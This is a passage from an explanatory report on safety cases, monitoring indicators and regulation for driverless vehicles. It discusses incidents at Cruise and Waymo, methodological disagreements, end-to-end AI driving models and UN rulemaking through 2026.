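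These conditions reduce risk in different ways. Suppose the developer of the example service predicts that a new release will seriously injure 0.6 cyclists a year, against a target of 0.4, and that half of the injuries will happen at night. If the taxis stopped driving at night, the figure would fall to 0.3. Halving the fleet's mileage would also reduce it to 0.3, but a cyclist who met a taxi would be in as much danger as before. A developer who uses mileage caps therefore needs a limit on predicted injuries per kilometre as well as per year.

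Allowing the board to approve a release that misses a target is useful when the release strands vehicles slightly too often but fixes a danger to cyclists. It also allows a board that is eager to launch to excuse every miss. Setting the targets beforehand makes this harder. The board could also record each missed target and why it accepted the miss, so that an assessor could check whether exceptions had become routine.

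### Release at BMW and Aurora

BMW applied a published safety framework when it developed and released its first Level 3 system, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the person behind the wheel looks away from the road. This ODD is far narrower than a driverless taxi's, so BMW's safety argument had to cover fewer kinds of situation. The paper's examples are somewhat unrealistic, particularly in their numbers, to make the method easier to follow. Outsiders therefore can't learn BMW's actual thresholds from them, and they can't learn Waymo's either.

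Aurora used a stricter rule for its driverless trucks, requiring itself to complete the safety case for the route between Dallas and Houston before the first runs there in spring 2025. It reported its progress to investors as a weighted percentage of completed claims. A single unfinished claim can delay a launch under this rule, whereas Waymo's board could weigh the gap against good results elsewhere. However, Aurora also decides what evidence completes a claim. It could accept a weak simulation as proof that its trucks can handle a burst tyre, and a truck might still crash when a tyre burst.

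### The organisation as evidence

A good way to audit a company's safety management system (SMS) is to pick an old problem and follow it through the records. For the example service, an auditor might choose a report that a taxi had braked late for a cyclist. The auditor would then check who assessed the report, how long that took, whether the fix reached every taxi, and whether anyone corrected the safety case.

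Safety culture is harder to assess because staff know what an auditor wants to hear. Anonymous surveys, private interviews and records of what happened to people who delayed a launch all help. The number of hazard reports is ambiguous on its own. If staff reported 200 hazards a month last year and 50 a month this year, the taxis may have improved, or staff may have stopped bothering to report hazards.

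The auditor also needs to know who can refuse a release. In Waymo's procedure the Safety Board can, while the owners of the test methods make recommendations. Favarò's team describes no veto for an owner who disagrees. The team does report that the people who wrote the safety case were independent of those who developed or ran the safety methods, and that another internal reviewer checks their work for bias, which gives some protection against wishful thinking. But all of them work for Waymo, so an auditor might ask for the minutes of a meeting at which an owner objected, to see what the board did.

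A good process lowers the chance of a bad product but doesn't remove it. Suppose each release of a driverless taxi's software contains two serious defects before review, and the review catches 95% of them. With four releases a year, 0.4 serious defects a year would still reach the road, or one every two and a half years. An auditor could find that everyone had followed the procedure, and only tests and road data could reveal the remaining defects.

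### An indicator for left turns

After release, the developer uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to check whether the claims in the safety case are still true. An SPI can do this without predicting crashes across the whole fleet.

Claim G6 in the repaired left-turn argument is a suitable one. It allows at most 0.5 collisions a year with oncoming drivers who break the rules. The 5,000 simulated encounters put the upper bound on the collision rate at 0.0006 per encounter, so they can support that limit only while the taxis have fewer than about 830 real encounters a year, or 69 a month.

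If the camera survey's figure of 300 encounters a year is right, the taxis should have about 25 a month. The developer sets the threshold at 40. With an average of 25, chance would produce 40 or more encounters in only about one month in 290. If the true average were 69, the count would almost certainly cross the threshold in the first month.

Suppose the taxis record 75 encounters in October, after the university has reopened. At that rate they would have 900 a year, too many for the simulations to support G6. The developer then has to revisit that branch of the argument, even though nobody has been hurt and the true collision rate may still be low.

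If 45 of the 75 encounters happened at four junctions, the developer could stop making unprotected left turns there the same day. That would leave 30 encounters a month and an upper bound of about 0.22 collisions a year. To resume these turns, the developer could simulate another 5,000 encounters. If none ended in a collision, the upper bound for all 900 encounters a year would be 0.27 collisions. The developer would also have to check that the simulated drivers behave like those the taxis now meet in term time.

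A taxi can't count an oncoming car that it doesn't detect, so this SPI can undercount. The developer could check the taxis' counts against counts from roadside cameras at a few junctions. False alarms are also a problem when there are many indicators. If each of 200 SPIs gave a false alarm one month in 290, staff would investigate about two every three months. That is manageable, but if the thresholds were much tighter, staff might start to ignore the warnings.

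### Reports to the authorities

According to GlobalAutoRegs, an annex to UN Regulation No. 185 explains which occurrences manufacturers will have to report. One example in the guidance is a system that doesn't reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes. An authority that received such a report could immediately identify which claim in the safety case had failed.

It is less clear when a manufacturer should report maintenance problems. One proposed edit on GlobalAutoRegs would replace wording about when a manufacturer "is expected" to report with a list of examples, such as a workshop that doesn't follow the manufacturer's repair instructions. This would give the manufacturer more room to decide what to report. A developer could write its own reporting rule into the safety case so that the decision doesn't depend on who is on duty.

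American operators already have to report crashes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. NHTSA could open an investigation quickly because the company had told it about the crash.

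### New software and new cities

After a software update, the developer has to repeat the old tests or explain why their results still apply. Repeating only the tests for the changed part takes less work, but a change in one part can alter how another behaves.

Introducing the update gradually can expose frequent mistakes, but it is much less useful for detecting a change in rare events such as injury crashes. If 25 of the example service's taxis ran a new release for a week, they would drive about 48,000 km. A fleet as safe as Waymo's would average about 0.02 injury crashes over that distance, so the trial would reveal almost nothing about injuries. Suppose, however, that each taxi passed a stopped school bus once a day on five school days, and the new software handled 2% of these encounters wrongly. There would be a 92% chance of at least one mistake in the 125 encounters, though someone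 would have to be checking for such mistakes to notice it.

A new city changes the safety argument even if the software stays the same. Favarò's team gives the example of two cities where the ODD includes rain of a certain intensity, but one city gets more of it. Waymo can allow fewer miles where it is less certain of the conditions. For the example service, a second city with three times as many rule-breaking drivers would push G6 over its limit on the first day. The developer would also have to recheck its assumptions about bus lanes, local traffic law and whether the fire brigade knows how to switch off a taxi.

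Regulators may need to approve the expansion as well. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved an amended ODD for Waymo in November 2025, and Waymo also had to file with the state's Public Utilities Commission.

How much authorities should check after each update is still under discussion. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities oversee how a company manages AI, including its data, its changes to models and its monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid re-approving every model update. The proposal would suit companies that release software every few weeks, but authorities would rely heavily on those companies to notice when an update had made their vehicles worse.

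### Cruise and the pedestrian in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

Cruise explained the failure in a recall report that November. The software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so the taxi tried to get out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The example service drives 31 million miles a year, so at those rates it could have had between three such collisions a year and one every three years.

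The failed claim was that a taxi reaches a safe state after a collision. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but the argument for it assumes that the taxi has correctly identified what it hit and that nobody is trapped. A reviewer looking for defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, could have questioned these assumptions before launch without any road data.

Cruise's monitoring worked in the narrow sense that the company learned about the dragging almost at once, but its reporting failed. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA and a later one. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. The agency said Cruise had shown it footage that ended with the taxi's first stop. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video.

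Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, later supported part of Cruise's account. It found that staff had intended to play the full video to regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees had known about it before those meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other things.

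In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. An audit of its safety management system that checked only for a reporting procedure and trained staff would not have revealed the problem. A better test would have been to compare what the company had told regulators about its last embarrassing incident with the recordings.

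### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's taxis have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the taxis predict other road users' behavior. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some taxis that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then wrongly registered that they were in the way, and drove on.

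The failed claim was that a taxi stays put until the bus switches off its signals. Two of Waymo's release criteria conflicted here, since one discourages unnecessary delays to other vehicles and the other requires taxis to obey traffic rules. The older feature hadn't made taxis move too early until the predictions changed, so testing only the changed part of the software would have been risky.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's Field Safety Committee ordered a fix on 30 October, and the company finished installing it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. By then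 police had issued 12 citations for the behaviour, but there had been no collisions.

Monitoring therefore detected the problem, but slowly. A developer could set the threshold for this SPI at a single event, because one taxi driving past a stopped bus is enough reason to question the claim. The developer could then check the latest software change and keep taxis away from schools at the start and end of the day, without having to ground the fleet at once.

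The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to suspend service after documenting 19 incidents of its vehicles illegally passing school buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall in December but considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

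The incidents continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo taxi stopped for a bus that was picking up children, and its driving system sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus, as did five human drivers.

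In this case the taxi had stopped and asked for help, so the immediate failure was in the claim that remote assistants give correct answers. Fixing the driving software wouldn't prevent wrong answers. A safety case for the whole service would need evidence about what assistants can see on their screens, how often they make mistakes and whether a taxi should act on one person's answer when children may be in the road. The five human drivers' behaviour doesn't excuse the mistake, because none of them drove as a competent and careful driver would.

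On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to find out whether the fix was adequate, and the query remains open. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That may reflect a real improvement, but citations are a poor SPI for this claim because the first known event didn't lead to one and schools are closed for much of the summer. Violations per thousand encounters with stopped buses, counted from the taxis' recordings and the buses' cameras, would be much better evidence.

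### Floods and roadworks in 2026

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo restricted its service the same day. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep taxis away from faster roads when flooding was likely. Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

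In effect, Waymo replaced a claim about driving with a claim about the ODD. It no longer had to argue that a taxi would stop for deep water on those roads, only that a taxi was unlikely to be there when they flooded. This is a quick and reasonable fix, but it needs different evidence. If a blocked drain flooded a road on a dry day, a restriction based on the weather forecast wouldn't keep taxis away.

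Another recall that spring is more informative, because Waymo had to restrict the same kind of driving twice. In Phoenix, six of its taxis drove past signs marking closed motorway ramps and into planned roadworks, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The Field Safety Committee met on 20 April and restricted motorway driving until the company had improved how it learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into motorway lanes where work was under way.

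NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area events to software that failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better information about planned closures could reduce how many taxis reached roadworks, but it didn't correct how they behaved there. This time the committee restricted motorway driving until engineers had found and addressed the causes. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and began reintroducing motorway trips on 25 June.

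The committee met within a day of both the later Phoenix events and those in California, so monitoring worked quickly each time. The decision to lift the first restriction was weak because the company had addressed one way of entering roadworks but not the broader claim that its taxis recognise them. Waymo's large reductions in injury crashes couldn't justify the decision either, because that comparison excludes motorways. Lifting a restriction is also a release decision, so the developer first needs evidence for the claim that failed.

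## Why no single method has won agreement

Before a release, Waymo's board weighs twelve criteria and Aurora completes a list of claims. The German VVM project expects every safety argument to quantify the risk. Nobody has shown that any of these approaches leads to safer vehicles than the others. Engineers and regulators give several explanations for the lack of agreement, some better supported by the evidence than others.

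### What the rules mean by "safe"

People may disagree about methods because they mean different things by safety. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, examined UN Regulation No. 157 (R157), the EU regulation of 2022, the German rules for automated vehicles and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. None of these texts defines safety or risk, so the team inferred the meanings from how each text uses the words. The German rules even conflict with themselves:

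| Text | Requirement | Standard it implies |
|---|---|---|
| German rules, on operation | The vehicle must not endanger life and limb | No risk at all |
| German rules, on approving an operating area | No significant danger beyond the usual risk of local traffic | As safe as human drivers |
| German rules, on test cases | Evidence of greater safety than human-driven vehicles | Safer than human drivers |
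| R157 | No more overall risk than a competently and carefully driven vehicle | As safe as careful drivers |
| British Act | Safety equal to or higher than that of careful and competent drivers | At least as safe as careful drivers |

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would meet the second German requirement but not the third. That conflict matters little in practice, because no developer could collect enough data to tell such a fleet from a slightly safer one. The first requirement is a bigger problem because, read literally, it is one that no vehicle on a public road could meet.

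The texts also differ on breaking traffic rules. The British Act requires an acceptably low risk of a traffic offence, while German law requires that the vehicle be able to comply with the rules by itself. If the German wording is read literally, a developer could lose its permit after a single violation.

Some of the confusion affects the evidence a developer must produce. The German rules require a time to collision of more than three seconds at junctions. To go below this, a manufacturer must carry out a safety evaluation, for which following ISO 26262 counts as the state of the art. But that standard deals with faults, so the manufacturer could meet the requirement without considering whether the car might pull out too early when nothing is broken.

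An authority can read such clauses sensibly, but Nolte and colleagues warn that courts may have to settle what they mean. The new UN rules have similar problems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom listed drafting errors in them in October 2026, including an illogical definition of "critical occurrence" and a missing definition of "area of operation".

Better definitions would help but wouldn't produce an agreed method. Waymo and VVM both make the absence of unreasonable risk their top claim, yet they disagree about how much to rely on numbers.

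### Traffic that nobody has seen yet

Burton and McDermid trace much of the difficulty to three kinds of uncertainty. Specification uncertainty is about what the vehicle should do, such as how much room to leave a child on a scooter. Technical uncertainty is about what it will do, for example when fog scatters the light from its headlamps. Assurance uncertainty is about whether the argument and evidence support the claim. More testing can reduce technical uncertainty but can't settle how much room to leave the child.

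Some researchers conclude that automated driving systems are so complex that some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain. ISO 21448 requires an argument that few enough remain, but it gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit. Every method must therefore assume something about traffic that nobody has seen. An engineer who relies on scenarios assumes that the listed scenarios resemble future traffic, while one who relies on mileage assumes that next year's streets and software will resemble last year's. Neither has the data to prove the other wrong.

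Agreement is easier where traffic is less open-ended, as expected if open-ended traffic is the cause of the disagreement. The EU has a strict collision rule for automated valet parking, and R157 provides reference drivers for motorway lane keeping, but the UN regulations set no numerical performance requirement for a city taxi. The pattern isn't perfect, because the two reference drivers in R157 give conflicting results even on a motorway.

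Burton and McDermid want regulators to consider how hard it is to model everything that matters to a given task. Reading speed-limit signs to warn a driver is much easier to assure than recognising pedestrians for a driverless car in a city. But no accepted criteria exist for measuring this difficulty, and Burton and McDermid expect any measure to be relative. A regulator could then say that a driverless city taxi needs a stronger argument than a parking system, but not how much stronger.

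### Different vehicles, different metrics

A lorry on a motorway and a taxi in a city centre can hurt people in different ways. The distance to the vehicle ahead is a good indicator of the lorry's risk, but it barely helps predict whether the taxi will hit a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. This supports Cieslik and colleagues' conclusion that nobody had found a single set of metrics that covered every function, use and ODD.

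Even for a single metric, people can choose the threshold on different grounds. The grounds Cieslik and colleagues list are the limits of the technology, how human drivers respond, what society accepts and what courts have decided. Each could give a different threshold for following distance on the same road.

Differences between vehicles help explain the lack of common metrics, but they don't explain why companies structure their safety arguments differently. Aurora, for example, uses one framework for both trucks and cars.

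Burton and McDermid want the industry to standardise risk criteria for individual scenarios. Every developer could then report, for example, its collisions per million unprotected left turns. That would be more informative than one accident rate for all driving, but a company whose vehicles turned only at quiet junctions would still look better than one whose vehicles turned at busy ones.

### Approval before sale or investigation afterwards

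Under type approval, a developer writes for an official who can refuse permission. According to a recital to the EU regulation, on EUR-Lex, automated driving systems are so complex that manufacturers' documentation has to supplement the performance requirements and tests. A European developer therefore has good reason to organise its documents around the regulation's clauses. An American developer can choose the form more freely but may have to defend the documents after a crash.

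This affects what companies write down and whom they try to convince, but it doesn't explain most of the disagreement about methods. Waymo and Aurora work under the same American system but chose different frameworks. The United States and the European Union both voted for the same global technical regulation in June 2026.

### Safety cases that stay private

Cieslik and colleagues reported that developers had been reluctant to share their safety cases, or even the format, until Aurora published its framework. The evidence remains private, so outsiders can't check whether one framework leads companies to find more problems than another.

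Even if companies published everything, that alone wouldn't show which framework is better. Suppose two driverless taxi companies use different frameworks and drive the same distance, and one has 20 injury crashes while the other has 30. The difference could come from the frameworks, the sensors, the streets or the skill of the engineers.

Researchers could get a clearer answer by planting 20 known errors in a complete safety case, writing it up in two formats and giving each version to separate teams of reviewers. If the teams found 15 errors in one format and 8 in the other, that would be good evidence for the first. But the researchers would need a safety case that goes all the way down to the test results.

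Engineers would probably disagree even without secrecy, because traffic is open-ended, but secrecy makes the disagreement very hard to resolve. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed confidentiality rules for sharing monitoring data, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The rules might make companies more willing to let authorities compare fleets, even if the public never saw the figures.

### When one model does all the driving

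An end-to-end system uses a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perceiving the street to deciding what to do. Safety arguments that divide the task by component are hard to apply to such a system. The left-turn argument for the example service has one branch for missed detections and another for collisions that happen even though the taxi detected everyone. An end-to-end model doesn't have to produce a list of the people it has detected, so the developer may be unable to tell which branch a collision belongs to.

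The developer would have to merge the two branches into one, with a limit of 1.5 collisions a year over 10 million turns. To support that limit with 95% confidence, it would need 20 million representative turns without a collision, which would take the fleet two years. It could simulate the turns instead, but the simulator would have to generate realistic camera images for every one. With a separate planner, the developer could test many situations by giving the software the positions of other road users.

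The combined branch does avoid one weakness of the old argument, because the planning team can no longer misunderstand a detection rate promised by a separate perception team.

Japan raised the issue at the UN group's October 2026 meeting. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan wrote in its paper that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy, because they depend less on detailed maps. It also warned that people can't easily see how such a system reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. That last problem would make it hard to meet SAE's proposed requirement to analyse the root cause of any collision during testing.

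Japan proposes that the group identify the issues, discuss them, and only then consider amendments. The discussion would include whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. This is a plan for reaching a position, and it does not yet cover what a developer should have to show.

### What is specific to AI

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from AI. Koopman has argued that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the traditional process in which engineers match each stage of design with a stage of testing. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, reply that open-ended traffic breaks it too, whatever kind of software drives the car. They consider three problems specific to AI: engineers can't follow the model's inner workings, small changes in the input can greatly change the output, and the developer has to show that its datasets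 are good enough.

Even the term "AI" has competing definitions. Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act defines it broadly enough to include any sufficiently complex rule-based program. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, covers only models that human knowledge does not completely define. A planner written entirely by hand could therefore count as AI under the Act but not under the specification.

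This argument is convincing for a pedestrian detector inside a conventional system, because the developer would need to understand the street just as well if the detector used hand-written rules. It is less convincing for an end-to-end system, where the part that engineers can't follow includes the whole driving task. They can still measure how the car drives, but they have fewer places to look for the cause when it drives badly.

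### What developers offer instead

The best-documented alternative from a developer is the Warwick and Wayve argument in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. The team considers it difficult to rely on standards alone for an end-to-end system because validated standards are lacking. Their argument follows the stages of work, so it doesn't require separate perception and planning components.

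Evidence about data then becomes more important. The team proposes scoring the training and test datasets against the ODD, and monitoring the system after release because traffic may come to differ from what the model learned. A good score could show that the data include plenty of cyclists at night, but the developer would still need to test the whole vehicle to show that the model has learned to leave them enough room.

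A developer can also add a separate safety mechanism. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the technology, finds that most published work reports better benchmark results, not formal guarantees. According to the review, practical systems will probably need mechanisms that monitor or constrain the learned planner while the car is driving. A developer could make separate claims about such a mechanism, for example that it stops the taxi from following too closely.

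A monitor helps less if it shares weaknesses with the model it checks. Suppose the model would make 100 dangerous moves a year and the monitor blocks 95% of them, leaving 5. If 20 of the 100 happen because glare blinds a camera that both rely on, the monitor might block none of those 20. Even if it still blocked 95% of the other 80, a total of 24 dangerous moves would remain.

Some newer systems also take spoken or written instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) divides the safety argument into claims that the car rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones, then considers nine situations, such as overtaking and reversing. For instance, the car should refuse to reverse if a passenger tells it to while somebody is walking behind it.

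Developers can use this division without knowing how the model is built, but it adds a second open-ended list, covering everything a passenger might say. The case study covers only a research system in a simulator, so it doesn't show that the approach would be enough for a car on the road.

### Whether to agree now

Regulators have good reason to wait before requiring a single method. If they had required every safety argument to have separate perception and planning branches, end-to-end systems would have been very hard to approve, even if they were safe. Rules can also adopt a weak method, as happened with R157. Its first reference driver became official guidance before anyone had tested it on real near-crashes, and it later compared badly with ordinary drivers.

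A poor method would also do more harm as fleets grew. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) cites a forecast of up to three million robotaxis by 2035. If three million robotaxis each drove as many hours as the example service's taxis and only just met the EU's indicative figure, they would cause 1,200 deaths a year. If a poor method let through fleets twice as dangerous, there would be another 1,200 deaths a year.

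The case against waiting for an agreed method is that somebody has to decide on each system in the meantime. Cieslik and colleagues observed that without such a method, the decision depends on the approval authority's opinion. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* calls an agreed state of the art decisive for enabling automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA, the international carmakers' association, warned the UN group years ago that diverging national rules were a risk and that legal uncertainty would delay products.

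Safety campaigners have a different objection to depending on individual authorities. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council objected that an EU committee could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads on the basis of one national approval. Tesla's system is driver assistance, so a person still supervises it. The concern would be more serious for a driverless taxi, because nobody on board could take over if the authority had approved an unsafe system.

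François Guichard, the secretary of GRVA, said in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that the new rules replace fragmented national approaches and give manufacturers regulatory certainty. The rules do largely replace differing national requirements, but a manufacturer can't be certain of the result while two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same safety case.

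Regulators could require every developer to state its assumptions, report a few common metrics and explain any result that falls short, while letting each developer choose how to structure its argument. This would make safety cases easier to compare without excluding new kinds of systems.

Burton and McDermid also describe a British proposal to split oversight between approval before launch and regulation of vehicles in use. If one manufacturer's vehicles exceeded the accident target, the in-use regulator would work with that company. If all manufacturers exceeded it equally, the regulator might conclude that the specifications were wrong and update them. This would let authorities correct a poor rule, although collecting enough data on deaths could take years.

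### The UN's second phase

Two UN bodies are now working on these problems. One, the Workshop on ADS Implementation, first met on 15 October 2026 and can continue until November 2028. Canada, France and Japan chair it, and OICA shares the secretariat with the TÜV Association, which represents inspection companies. According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants will share their experience with the two UN regulations and their interpretations of them, so that countries apply them uniformly. The workshop can also propose amendments.

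The workshop could best reduce reliance on individual opinions by giving several authorities the same sample safety case to assess. If they disagreed, it could identify which clause or piece of evidence caused the disagreement. Its published aims include sharing best practice but not such an exercise.

A second-phase working group, ADS2, will draft the amendments. It will first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda includes safety-case provisions, end-to-end systems, assessments of the competent and careful driver, and safety performance indicators. The group should deliver intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029.

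The European Commission's proposed topics for this phase include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, mutual recognition of certificates for safety management systems, and a clearer route from monitoring results to a review of the approval. The clearer route would matter most if a safety case proved wrong after launch, because a manufacturer's report could then lead the authority to reconsider the approval.

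ADS2 has to decide by consensus, and its proposals must be technology-neutral. The neutrality requirement could conflict with Japan's suggestion to consider requirements specific to end-to-end systems. The group could avoid the conflict by requiring every developer, however its software is built, to be able to reconstruct what its vehicle did before a crash and show that a fix works. Developers whose software has separate components might find this easier than those using an end-to-end model.
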